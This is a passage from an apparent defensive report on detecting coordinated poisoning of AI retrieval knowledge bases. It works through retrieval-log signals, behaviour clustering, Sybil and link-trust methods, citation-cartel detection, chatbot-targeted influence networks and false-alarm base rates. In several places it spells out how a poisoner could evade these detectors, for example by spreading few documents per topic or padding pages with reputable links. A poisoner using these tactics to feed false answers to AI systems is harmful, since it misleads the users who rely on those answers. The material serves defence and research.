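| Security Stack Exchange | 67,941 | 16.7% | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia (FEVER) | 96,561 | 66.7% | 9.7 |

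The figures of fewer than ten alerts a day, which would be easy to review, don't seem to come from a working system. Each is exactly 0.01% of the number of documents, which is how many legitimate documents one pass through the collection would wrongly flag. Thornton describes the same rate as one false alarm per 10,000 retrievals. If so, the daily number would depend on how many questions people ask.

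The recall figures are also uncertain. Thornton calls the detection results exploratory and gives no sample size for them. The comparison of the two collections used nine attacks on each, with 18 poisoned documents per collection. If the recall figures come from those documents, they represent 3 and 12 detections. The better result on Wikipedia is surprising because the poisoned documents there appeared for at least half of the ordinary questions, which should have lowered their scores.

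Recall on the security collection is probably low because many honest pages there discuss attacks and emergency access, so the system also retrieves them mainly for sensitive questions. Thornton also tried looking for documents that the system repeatedly retrieves together, which is a more direct sign of coordination. This did worse on both collections, probably because the system also retrieves honest documents on the same topic together.

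A retrieval log can reveal a poisoned document only after the system has used it, perhaps many times. An attacker who knows about the measure can also write documents that match some harmless questions, or send those questions to the system to increase the ordinary count.

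## Linking sources that behave alike

Arrival counts and similarity scans mainly examine documents. A defender can also look for sources of those documents, such as websites or accounts, that repeatedly do the same things. Six websites with pages about the same pond weedkiller may be unrelated. If the same six also publish pages about the same discontinued child seat and the same county judge, they are more likely to have a common owner. Researchers developed this kind of comparison mainly to find groups of fake or hijacked accounts on social media.

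### Coordinated and inauthentic

In 2018, Facebook popularised the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of accounts or pages working together to mislead people about who they are or what they are doing. The definition is about conduct, so the company could remove a network without deciding whether its posts were true.

Comparing how sources behave can reveal coordination, but showing that somebody is hiding their identity usually takes other information, such as company records. Coordinated sources can be authentic, like a charity's volunteers who all post the same message one morning under their own names. A restaurant owner who writes one review under a false name is inauthentic but acts alone. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) state in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* that their method doesn't establish whether a group is authentic or what it intends.

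Evidence of coordination is useful even when everyone involved is honest. If five local newspapers belong to one company and print the same article, an AI system shouldn't treat them as five independent sources.

### From shared items to groups

Pacheco and colleagues describe a general method that covers many earlier ones. Applied to the sources of a knowledge base, it has four steps:

1. Choose a kind of item that independent sources would seldom have in common, such as images, narrow topics or posting times. Make a table with a row for each source and a column for each item, and leave out sources with too few items to judge.
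2. Give common items less weight. A standard weight is the number of times the source used the item, multiplied by ln(N/n), where N is the number of sources and n is the number that used that item.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each pair of rows.
4. Keep only the strongest links. Sources that connect to one another, directly or through others, form a group.

Suppose 10,000 domains supply the example knowledge base. Of these, 5,000 have supplied documents on a national election, 2,000 on flu vaccines, and ten on each of three narrow topics: the weedkiller, the child seat and the judge. The election then has a weight of 0.69, flu vaccines 1.61 and each narrow topic 6.91. Four of the domains have supplied one document on each of these topics:

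- Domain A: election, weedkiller, child seat
- Domain B: election, weedkiller, child seat, judge
- Domain C: election, flu vaccines, child seat, judge
- Domain D: election, flu vaccines

| Pair | Topics in common | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Election, weedkiller, child seat | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| A and C | Election, child seat | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| A and D | Election | 0.41 | 0.03 |
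| B and C | Election, child seat, judge | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| B and D | Election | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| C and D | Election, flu vaccines | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Without weights, C looks almost as similar to D as to B. The weights separate these pairs because thousands of domains cover elections and flu vaccines. If the defender keeps links above 0.75, A and C both connect to B, so the three form a group that excludes D.

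A real test would need more documents from each domain. If two domains have each supplied only one document, and both documents are about the election, their similarity is 1 no matter how little weight the election has. Pacheco and colleagues therefore excluded accounts with fewer than five posts with images in one case and fewer than ten retweets in another. A minimum like this would seriously limit detection in a knowledge base, because an attacker could avoid comparison by setting up six websites with one page each.

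The cut-off for strong links also needs care. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5% of links in two of their cases and the top 1% in a third. In the example, the 5,000 domains covering the election make up 12.5 million pairs with some similarity, so the top 0.5% would be more than 62,000 links. If those links were spread evenly over 10,000 domains, they would join nearly all the domains into one group. A fixed percentage also keeps some links even if nobody is coordinating.

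Pacheco and colleagues suggest a better test for future work: shuffle the table many times and see how often chance produces a similarity as high as the real one. For a knowledge base, the defender could randomly reassign topics to domains while keeping the same number of topics per domain and domains per topic. But shuffling would remove honest specialisation, so gardening sites, which share gardening topics far more often than chance predicts, would still look coordinated.

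### What the method found on Twitter

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five Twitter datasets, using a different kind of item each time. It worked best with behaviour that has few innocent explanations. In one case, they found 7,879 accounts that had used the same username as another account at a different time. One group of six accounts rotated seven usernames, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and ran fake fundraising campaigns to take money from both Trump's supporters and his opponents.

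In other cases, the researchers found open activism. Around the 2018 US midterm elections, they flagged 1,809 accounts by linking those that posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts whose posts came from Backfire Trump, an app that sent President Trump a message whenever somebody died from gun violence. One of the smallest was a pair that shared a list of candidates endorsed by an animal-welfare organisation. During the Hong Kong protests, accounts that posted the same images formed three groups with 315 members, some supporting the protests and some opposing them.

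Software that looks for automated accounts would have missed many of these groups. In two of the three cases where the researchers could check, most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of human users.

The last case involved "pump and dump" schemes, in which fraudsters promote a cryptocurrency to raise its price and then sell their own holdings. The researchers linked accounts that repeatedly posted within the same 30-minute periods. Some of the groups they found promoted particular coins, but others posted spam or advertisements. Precision was low because much of the data had nothing to do with cryptocurrencies, although the unrelated accounts were also coordinated. A defender would have the same problem if a scan for poisoning mostly found ordinary marketing.

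### Adding a time limit

Many honest accounts share the same link or follow the same page, but they are less likely to do so repeatedly at almost the same time. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes several methods that use this difference. A study of propaganda against the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria, used one of them to link accounts that retweeted the same message within ten seconds of its appearance.

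Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, used timing to find fraudulent Likes on Facebook pages. People who sell Likes need many accounts to Like each page, but Facebook's other security measures make it hard to control many accounts. Sellers therefore reuse the accounts they have. CopyCatch looks for a group that meets three conditions:

- It contains at least n accounts.
- All of them Liked the same m or more pages.
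- For each page, all their Likes fall within a window of fixed length, such as a week.

CopyCatch gives each page its own time window, so a seller can't avoid detection by serving one customer in January and another in July. In practice, it also catches accounts that match on most of the pages but not all.

Finding every such group exactly would take too much computing time, so CopyCatch starts from thousands of randomly chosen Likes. For each one, it collects accounts that Liked the same page at about the same time and checks which other pages they Liked together. It then adjusts the pages and the time windows to fit the accounts better, and repeats the process a few times.

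Facebook ran CopyCatch regularly. Its employees investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught in February 2013, and all 22 involved deception. Fake accounts were responsible for only five. Malicious browser extensions had produced the Likes in 13, and the other four involved stolen passwords, malware or tricking users. Many of the accounts therefore probably belonged to real people, so checking the accounts' age or earlier activity might not have exposed them.

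The check of 22 groups measures precision but not how many attacks CopyCatch missed. Beutel and colleagues ran CopyCatch 20 times from different random starting points. After the eleventh run, an average of only 13% of the users caught in each run were new, so the runs were finding most of what CopyCatch could find. However, it would never find attacks that didn't meet its definition. The researchers also hid 20 attacks in an artificial network with 410 million links. One run found nearly all the attackers in the larger attacks and flagged no honest users, but it had trouble with attacks that only just met the definition.

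### Why the limit works less well for a knowledge base

Even when attackers know the rules, CopyCatch limits what they can do. Suppose an attacker controls N′ accounts, wants Likes for M′ pages and deals with one page at a time. The attacker can use every account on the first m − 1 pages, but only n − 1 accounts on each later page. The most Likes the attacker can add at once is:

(m − 1)N′ + (n − 1)(M′ − m + 1)

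Beutel and colleagues give an example with limits of 20 accounts, five pages and one week. For an attacker with 1,000 accounts and 100 pages, the formula gives 5,824 Likes, compared with 100,000 if there were no limits. After that, each page can gain fewer than 20 Likes a week. A cleverer attacker might get more, but the researchers couldn't calculate how many more without solving a graph theory problem posed in 1951.

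A defender could apply the same rule to a knowledge base, with domains in place of accounts and topics in place of pages. Suppose the defender investigates any three domains that supply documents on the same three topics, if the documents on each topic arrive within a week of each other. An attacker with six domains could still place six documents on each of two topics and two on every other topic without triggering an investigation. Although two Likes are useless to a Facebook page, two documents may be enough to change an AI system's answer, as they usually were in the experiments by Zou and colleagues.

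The rule would also flag many honest websites, since any three newspapers are likely to cover the same three stories in a week. Facebook could set limits that honest users rarely reached and still stop large attacks, but limits that high would miss small campaigns against a knowledge base. Counting only narrow topics would remove many false alarms, but the rule would still catch an attacker only if they used the same domains on several of those topics.

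### Larger applications

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which clusters accounts that often perform similar actions at around the same time. CopyCatch also relies on timing, but it searches for a set of accounts and a set of pages together. SynchroTrap requires only loose synchronisation, and the actions don't have to be Likes. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, it uncovered more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns.

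A more recent application is on GitHub, where programmers publish software in collections called repositories. Users can star a repository, and other programmers often treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) presents StarScout, a tool that searches for unusual patterns in who starred what between 2019 and 2024. Fake-star activity grew rapidly in 2024. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived repositories containing phishing malware, which steals information such as passwords. Many others promoted AI or cryptocurrency projects.

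The accounts in these campaigns did little else on the site, which makes them easier to detect but also risks false positives. A student who joins GitHub for a course, stars the three repositories the teacher recommends and never returns would leave a similar record, as would the rest of the class. The word "suspected" in the title matters because unusual activity doesn't prove that anybody paid for a star.

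The study also found that fake stars helped a repository attract attention for less than two months and harmed it in the long term. Poisoning a knowledge base may not have these drawbacks, because a document can stay there for years and users who see only the answer have no reason to lose trust in the document behind it.

### Honest groups that act together

Students on a course are one example of an honest community whose members behave alike. Supporters of a political party share the same articles on the same day, and members of a fan club follow the same pages within hours of an announcement. A method may easily separate a campaign from randomly chosen users, who have little in common, but separating it from these communities is harder.

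Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested whether patterns of coordination could distinguish disinformation campaigns from legitimate activity on Twitter. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of campaign activity that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

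The detector scored 0.98 out of 1 on later activity by campaigns it had been trained on. On activity unlike its training data, the score fell to 0.71, mainly because of more false positives. If recall had stayed at 0.98, precision would have fallen to about 56%, meaning that about 44% of what the detector flagged would have been legitimate. Vargas and colleagues conclude that coordination can provide evidence of disinformation, but that the method needs more work before it is used on a large scale.

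Facebook's result of 22 correct groups out of 22 is consistent with this. CopyCatch looked for one extreme pattern, with limits chosen so that honest users would rarely reach them, while the detector in the Twitter study had to recognise campaigns in general. Pacheco and colleagues also avoid claiming to recognise malicious intent, and they recommend that a person inspect each group before drawing conclusions.

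Some sources in a knowledge base behave alike for legitimate reasons. Newspapers in one chain share articles, hospitals in one network publish the same leaflets, and a manufacturer's dealers copy its product pages. These groups are the most likely to cause false alarms, and a low false positive rate on randomly chosen websites is little evidence that the detector handles them correctly. An operator can list several such groups in advance and measure how often the detector flags them.

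### Networks aimed at chatbots

*The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites about US elections, which the Israeli security company VisionHeight reported in October 2026. VisionHeight's first report covered 37 websites in six states, and it later found the operation in at least 14 states. Each state usually had five or six sites, with names like Wolverine State Report and Peach State Bulletin. Some posed as news outlets and others as opinion sites.

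Three features linked the sites or suggested that their audience was software:

- They repeated a template hundreds of times, stating that a candidate was "the stronger choice" for voters who cared about an issue such as housing or taxes.
- They cited one another, which made each look like an established local source.
- Their settings specifically allowed the major US AI companies to collect their pages, whereas many news sites block this.

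The template is probably the best evidence of a common origin. A table of topics would connect the five or six sites in one state, but it might not connect Georgia's sites to Michigan's, because they covered different races. A defender who replaced the names of candidates and issues with placeholders could find the same sentence in both states' sites. The defender would need to read the text to do this, but not judge whether it is true.

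Allowing AI companies to collect pages is much weaker evidence, since any business that wants chatbots to mention it has a reason to allow this. Still, the practice seems common in these operations. *AI Manipulation* describes one in which 98% of the pages examined let AI crawlers extract text without limits. Chatbots or other sources had cited the operation's content through 437 different links, spread over sites that reinforced one another.

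A campaign may also leave little material to compare. In the US network, VisionHeight counted about 460 pages across the 14 states, which is only about six per site if each state had five or six sites. Requiring ten items per source, as Pacheco and colleagues did for retweets, would exclude many of these sites. A defender could lower the minimum or count the repeated sentences as items instead of whole pages.

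Fraudsters have used similar methods to reach people who need customer support. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) reports on the Dark Sourcery campaign, which got false telephone numbers, e-mail addresses and links into the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Contact details could help link sources, because the attacker can reword every page and buy a new domain for each one, but victims still have to reach somebody who works for the attacker. If twelve unrelated websites give the same support number for six different companies, a defender has a good reason to call those companies, though some will turn out to use the same call centre.

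### Did the networks change the answers?

Finding a network doesn't show that it had much influence. VisionHeight confirmed that Perplexity cited one of the fake local sites as its first source for an answer, but one citation can't show how often voters saw such answers or whether they believed them.

The same question arises about Pravda, a Russian propaganda network. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, exposed the network. The case for taking such networks seriously rests largely on tests of what chatbots repeat. Lawfare describes a July 2024 test in which NewsGuard found that ten leading AI models together repeated false stories from another Russian operation, Storm-1516, 31.75% of the time. The models did not identify sites such as the "Boston Times" as propaganda rather than local newspapers.

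Even if that result is right, propaganda networks may not have changed chatbots' answers in general. When a false story appears only on propaganda sites, their pages may be the only ones that match a question about it, a gap researchers call a data void. A test that asks about invented stories will find many data voids, but ordinary users may seldom ask such questions. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, poisoning rarely worked once many documents gave the correct answer, which supports part of this argument.

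Both explanations can be true, since an attacker can choose subjects that reliable sources haven't covered. To measure a network's influence on ordinary answers, researchers would have to ask the questions people normally ask, then compare the answers with and without the network's pages in the search results. Counting how often a chatbot repeats a false story isn't enough, because the story may have reached it another way. Less than two weeks after a fake video about a Texas Senate candidate appeared on 20 October 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reported that AI tools from Google and Microsoft had repeated the video's claims.

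A single website can also have more influence than a network. In *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Werdmuller (2026) cites *Washington Post* tests involving the Ballot Brief, a site that one person built with AI and runs. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the US election, and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Comparing sources can't detect this kind of influence, because there is only one source. With a log of retrieved documents, the operator could at least count how many answers depended on one site.

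## Following links and citations between sources

Comparing behaviour requires several documents from each source, so it can't connect six websites that publish one page each. Those websites may still link to one another, and established websites may or may not link to them. An attacker can create any number of links between false websites but should find it harder to get links from honest ones. Several methods rely on that difference.

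### Why false identities are hard to rule out

The term "Sybil" comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), a paper about networks in which computers store files or do calculations for one another. These networks give the same job to several computers in case one is run by someone dishonest, but this doesn't help if that person runs them all.

Douceur asked how a member of a network could tell whether two strangers were separate when no central authority vouched for them. One way is to have every stranger solve a hard puzzle at the same moment, but an attacker with 20 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as 20 members. If the puzzles are given at different times, a single computer can pass as any number of members by solving them one after another.

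Letting members vouch for newcomers has a similar weakness. If a network accepts anyone whom three members vouch for, an attacker with three identities in the network can use them to admit an unlimited number of others. Even an attacker with one weak computer can join under many names if members test newcomers at different times. With 90 honest members, the attacker can show a different identity to each group of three and join under 30 names.

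Douceur concluded that a large network without a central authority can't rule out Sybils under realistic conditions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that a central authority would have to give each participant exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no way to ensure this. Domain registries are central authorities, but they don't limit how many domains one person can buy. One person can therefore have as many false identities on the web as they can pay for.

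### Limiting what false accounts gain

A network that can't prevent false accounts can still try to limit their influence. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) starts from a network in which each link represents real trust between two people. Attackers can link their own accounts freely, but they need an honest person's agreement to link a false account to an honest one. This kind of link is called an attack edge. If there are many false accounts and few attack edges, those edges form a bottleneck between the false accounts and the honest ones.

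A random walk makes use of the bottleneck. It starts at an honest account and repeatedly follows a randomly chosen link. In the three real networks that Yu and colleagues measured, 10 to 20 steps were enough for a walk's position to depend very little on where it started. If there are n honest accounts and g attack edges, the chance that a walk of l steps from a random honest account crosses an attack edge is at most:

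g × l / n

With a million honest accounts, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, that is 2%.

SybilLimit uses random walks to decide which accounts to accept. It accepts at most O(log n) false accounts per attack edge, where n is the number of honest accounts, no matter how many false accounts the attacker creates. In a simulated network of a million honest accounts, it accepted about ten false accounts per attack edge, compared with nearly 2,000 for an earlier method, SybilGuard.

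A limit of ten fake identities per attack edge (a link from an honest node to a fake one) is strict enough to make it hard for one person to outvote a million others, because the attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges. The same limit is too loose for a knowledge base, where an attacker with six poisoned websites would need only one link from an honest site to stay within it.

### How SybilRank works

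Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, turned the same idea into a ranking called SybilRank. It has three steps:

1. Choose some accounts that a person has checked, called seeds, and divide a fixed amount of trust equally among them.
2. In each round, have every account split all its trust equally among its neighbours. Stop after about log n rounds, where n is the number of accounts.
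3. Divide each account's trust by its number of links and rank the accounts. Those at the bottom are the most likely to be fake.

The second step follows this formula, where T is an account's trust, i is the round and the sum covers every neighbour u of account v:

Tᵢ(v) = Σ Tᵢ₋₁(u) / links(u)

An example adapted from the paper has five honest accounts, A to E, and four false ones, F to I. The honest links are A–B, A–C, A–E, B–C, C–D and D–E. The false accounts have the links F–G, F–I, G–H, G–I and H–I, and E–F is the only attack edge. The seeds, C and D, start with 324 units of trust each.

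In the first round, C gives 108 units each to A, B and D, while D gives 162 each to C and E. In the second, E gives 54 units each to A, D and F, and F is the first false account to receive any. After four rounds, the honest accounts hold 550 of the 648 units.

| Account | Links | Trust after four rounds | Trust per link | Trust per link with four more attack edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 3 | 144 | 48.0 | 21.2 |
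| B, honest | 2 | 92 | 46.0 | 19.0 |
| C, honest seed | 3 | 131 | 43.7 | 20.6 |
| D, honest seed | 2 | 93 | 46.5 | 23.3 |
| E, honest | 3 | 90 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| F, false | 3 | 54 | 18.0 | 19.4 |
| G, false | 3 | 16 | 5.3 | 21.3 |
| H, false | 2 | 12 | 6.0 | 16.8 |
| I, false | 3 | 16 | 5.3 | 20.2 |

Every honest account ranks above every false one. The process has to stop early, because after more than 50 rounds every account would have about 27 units per link and the ranking would be meaningless.

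The last column shows the result if the attacker also persuades A, B, C and D to accept one link each, adding A–I, B–G, C–F and D–H. After four rounds, the false account G ranks second, ahead of the seed C, and the honest account B ranks eighth out of nine. The false accounts didn't need to change any of the links among themselves.

### Fake accounts at Tuenti and Renren

Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. They used software to divide the network into 595 communities, inspected four accounts in each and used those that looked genuine as seeds. Spreading the seeds across communities lets trust reach honest communities that have few links to the rest.

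The researchers then checked samples from the bottom of the ranking. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that users had reported were fake. They estimated that employees would need 570 hours to find 180,000 fake accounts with SybilRank, and 10,300 hours to find as many by checking users' reports.

Above the lowest 200,000 accounts, the share of fakes dropped to about 50% and then about 10%, because some fake accounts had befriended many real users. Tuenti kept the total number of fakes confidential, so the share that SybilRank missed is unknown. The researchers postponed judging very new accounts, which have few links whether they are honest or not. A knowledge base can't easily do the same, since a poisoned page is often new when the system first retrieves it.

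Results from Renren, a Chinese social network, were much less favourable to this approach. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) extended a 2011 study and examined 667,723 fake accounts that Renren had banned. The paper gives both 70% and 80% as the share that had no links to other fake accounts. The rest formed 7,094 separate groups, and every group had more links to honest accounts than among its own members. The largest group contained 63,541 fake accounts, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million links to honest accounts, or about 155 links to honest accounts per fake.

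The operators of these fake accounts sent friend requests to popular users, who often accept strangers. Honest people accepted only 26% of the requests, but the fakes sent so many that they still made many friends. The links between fakes were mostly accidental, because the fakes had become popular enough to attract requests from one another.

The Tuenti and Renren results are compatible. Tuenti was invitation-only, so each fake started with a link to whoever had invited it, and many fakes there were densely connected. SybilRank can work without such connections, but it needs attack edges to be scarce, and they weren't on Renren. Renren had found most of the fakes through spam, unusual activity or users' complaints, so the Renren study may have missed groups of inactive fakes that linked mainly to one another.

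Later methods added information about how people respond to fake accounts. *Integro* predicts which honest users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that in a later test at Tuenti, its precision was up to about ten times that of SybilRank. SybilRank's precision must therefore have been about 10% or less in part of that comparison, far below the 90% in the original test. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a Facebook method that can judge new accounts from a few friend requests, partly because recipients respond differently to fakes. The web has no equivalent record, because websites can link to each other without permission and nobody logs a decision not to link.

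### Spreading trust across the web

Search engines faced a similar problem earlier. Spammers exploited PageRank, which rewards pages for their incoming links, by building link farms, which are large groups of worthless pages that all link to the page they want to promote. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, replaced PageRank's equal starting scores with trust that begins only at sites a person has checked. In each round, a site's new score is:

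0.85 × trust received through links + 0.15 × its share of the starting trust

A site splits its trust equally among the sites it links to, so a link from a site with three links passes on more trust than one from a site with hundreds. A link farm with no links from outside gets no trust, however large it is.

The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones. In the paper's seven-page example, one mistaken link from a good page gave a bad page a score of 0.13, above the 0.12 of another good page. A third good page scored 0 because nothing linked to it. Spammers can also get links from good pages by posting them on message boards or by offering something useful, such as copies of software manuals, on a site with hidden links to spam.

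Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. They shortlisted sites whose links led to many others, inspected 1,250 and chose 178 as seeds. To measure the results, one of the researchers judged a sample of 1,000 sites. Of the 748 that were usable, 135 were spam. The researchers divided the sites into 20 groups by PageRank score, from 86 sites in the highest group to five million in the lowest, and made TrustRank groups of the same sizes. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam, while almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam.

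TrustRank was much less useful lower in its ranking. About 86% of the sampled sites in its top ten groups were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and these groups contained only 55% of the good sites. TrustRank also couldn't rank the 13 million sites, 43% of the total, that had no incoming links. This mattered little to a search engine, which already placed such sites low in its results. But a knowledge base that searches by meaning may put an unlinked page first because it closely matches the question.

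### Journals that cite one another too often

Link analysis can also start without trusted seeds by looking for groups whose members cite one another more than expected. Academic journals have a reason to cite one another, because their impact factor depends on how often other papers cite their articles from the previous two years. Some editors have formed citation cartels, in which they arrange for their journals to cite one another.

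Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, developed a method called CIDRE to find such groups. Two journals in the same field naturally cite each other often, so CIDRE first sorts journals into blocks that roughly match research fields. It then calculates how many citations journal i should give journal j:

expected = (made by i × received by j × from i's block to j's block) / (made by i's block × received by j's block)

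Suppose journal i makes 500 citations and journal j receives 400. Both belong to a block of journals that makes 20,000 citations and receives 20,000, including 16,000 within the block. The expected number of citations from i to j is 500 × 400 × 16,000 / (20,000 × 20,000), or 8. If i cites j 90 times, that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

CIDRE keeps only links with significantly more citations than expected. For each journal, it calculates what share of the journal's outgoing citations go to other group members through these links, and what share of its incoming citations come from them. It removes journals with both shares below 15%, then recalculates and repeats until none are left to remove. In the example, the shares are 18% for i and 22.5% for j, so both stay. CIDRE then flags any connected group with more than 50 citations between its members.

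Across 48,821 journals, CIDRE flagged 184 groups from 2010 to 2019, with an average of four journals each. The researchers compared these with 22 groups that the publisher of the impact factor had suspended from its rankings for excessive citations between journals. CIDRE found 12 of the 22, including 11 by the year of the suspension. It missed some of the others because of incomplete data. For example, one group depended on two papers that were missing from the database after their retraction, and CIDRE found the group when the researchers restored them. Three standard methods for finding closely connected communities found none of the 22, probably because ordinary research fields are closely connected too.

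CIDRE also flagged 159 groups that the publisher had never suspended. Some of these may be cartels the publisher missed, but several had innocent explanations. For example, the *Keats-Shelley Journal* publishes an annual bibliography, and one edition supplied all of the journal's citations to seven other literary journals.

Two other cases show that citation patterns reveal little about intent. Two crystallography journals told authors who used a particular program to cite the paper describing it, and those citations raised another journal's impact factor. Two surgery journals required authors to cite a set of reporting guidelines, with a similar effect. But in the surgery case, the person who wrote the guidelines was also an editor of both the journal that gained citations and one of the journals that supplied them. The researchers discovered this by examining the editorial boards, not the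 citations.

### Finding unreliable news sites from their links

Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, applied link analysis to news websites without using their text. They collected reliability ratings for 3,211 sites, mostly from the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check. For each site, they also collected 24 measurements, such as how many university sites linked to it, and recorded the ten sites that linked to it most and the ten it linked to most.

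A model using only the measurements identified unreliable sites with an F1 score of 0.96 on a benchmark of 137 sites. On the larger collection, the score was 0.76, or 0.82 for a model that also used the links between sites. These tests measure how well the models match human ratings of reliability, not how well they detect sites working together.

Surprisingly, outgoing links were generally more informative than incoming ones. The researchers suggest that a site's outgoing links reflect its owner's intentions. Checking these links may work when owners don't expect it, but a poisoner who knows about the test can link to reputable sites.

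Carragher and colleagues also searched for unreliable sites that weren't yet on any list. They assumed that sites linking heavily to several known unreliable sites would also link to unknown ones. Starting from 1,179 unreliable sites, they found 270 such sites. They followed those sites' links to 11,600 candidates, which they narrowed to about 2,000 with classifiers. In a sample of 200, 47% frequently published misinformation. Most of the sites wrongly flagged weren't news outlets, and 83% of the news outlets in the sample were unreliable.

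The method has a serious limitation for finding new campaigns. The researchers excluded any site with fewer than 10,000 incoming links, mainly to remove dead sites, but this also removed more than 500 live ones. A network of recently created local news sites could easily fall below that minimum.

Old links can also help expose a site that has changed hands. They often remain after the original content has gone, so gardening clubs may still link to a domain that a new owner has turned into a medical site. Carragher and colleagues recommend looking for such mismatches. A defender could check for them on old domains that an attacker may have bought for their reputation.

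### What carries over to a knowledge base

Many knowledge bases have few links to analyse. A company's manuals and support records rarely cite one another, and software that extracts text from web pages may discard the links unless the defender stores them. Attackers often don't need links, because embedding search ignores them. Links matter more in live web search, because search engines often use them to rank pages.

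Outgoing links to reputable sites shouldn't make a page more trustworthy, because an attacker can easily cite a health agency on every page. Suppose six poisoned sites each link to each of the other five ten times. If each site also adds 300 links to reputable pages, the share of its outgoing links that stay within the group falls from 100% to 14%, just under CIDRE's limit. But if nobody else links to the six sites, all of their incoming links still come from the group, so CIDRE can flag them. The attacker can avoid this by linking each pair of sites only once or not at all, as with most of the fake accounts on Renren.

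Incoming links from trusted sites are better evidence, but only if the trusted site controls what appears on its pages. A link in a newspaper article usually reflects an editor's decision, while one in the comments below it may come from the attacker. Websites that host many people's pages are hard to score as a whole. Gyöngyi and colleagues left 22 such hosts out of their evaluation because they couldn't classify them as good or bad. If a defender trusts all of Reddit equally, an attacker can get a trusted link just by posting there.

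A lack of incoming links is weak evidence against a site. New sites haven't had time to attract links, and a small charity or a newspaper in a minority language may never get many from the sites a defender chose as seeds. If 43% of the 10,000 domains in the example knowledge base had no incoming links, as in the AltaVista data, removing them would eliminate 4,300 sources. The choice of seeds can also skew the results. About 90% of the sites in Carragher and colleagues' collection were in the United States, as were 80% of the new sites they found. Choosing seeds in every language and subject, as Cao and colleagues did for communities at Tuenti, would reduce this problem but would require people who can judge those sources.

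There is still little evidence from retrieval systems themselves. Jin and colleagues' CleanBase also builds a graph, but bases it on text similarity rather than links. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* with SecureCollaRAG, which checks where documents came from using a neural network that calculates credibility scores from a graph. They report that it resists attackers even when the participants hold different kinds of data. However, SecureCollaRAG relies on several parties checking knowledge together, so the result is only weak evidence for how well the method would work for a single operator who collects pages from the open web.

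Defenders can use links cautiously by estimating how many independent sources support an answer. If six sites make the same claim and all their trust comes through one link from an established site, a defender could count them as one source until other evidence shows they are separate. An honest small site would stay in the knowledge base, while an attacker would need several links from trusted sites to make six sites count as six sources.

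## Combining the signals and counting false alarms

On the NQ dataset, CleanBase flagged about 450 of the 500 poisoned documents that Jin and colleagues had added, but also flagged 1.8% of the clean ones, or about 48,000. Its precision was therefore about 0.9%. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flagged document would need about 1,600 hours.

### Why most alarms are false

The low precision comes from the base rate, the share of all documents that are poisoned. In this test it was 500 in about 2.7 million, or one in 5,400. Catching every poisoned document would have raised precision only to 1.0%. To reach 50%, CleanBase would have had to cut its false positive rate to about 0.017%, roughly a hundredth of what it was.

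Five hundred poisoned documents is also a heavy attack, equal to 100 campaigns at once. If CleanBase performed equally well on the example knowledge base of 2 million documents, with a single campaign of six poisoned documents, it would flag five or six of them and 36,000 honest documents.

Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten entries. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every break-in could flag only one in 100,000 harmless entries. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson also cites research on power stations and factories which suggests that most operators lose faith in a device well before half of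 its alarms are false, though nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

### Multiplying the evidence

One weak alarm says little, but several together can say a lot. Bayes' rule shows how much. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. After an alarm:

new odds = old odds × P(alarm if there is a campaign) / P(alarm if there is none)

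Suppose attackers start one campaign a month somewhere among the example knowledge base's 10,000 topics, and all six documents arrive on the same day. A month has 300,000 topic-days (one topic on one day), so the odds that a given topic-day contains a campaign start at about 1 to 300,000. The defender has three signals:

- A burst alarm at eight documents goes off on 59% of topic-days with a campaign and 0.11% of those without, which multiplies the odds by about 540.
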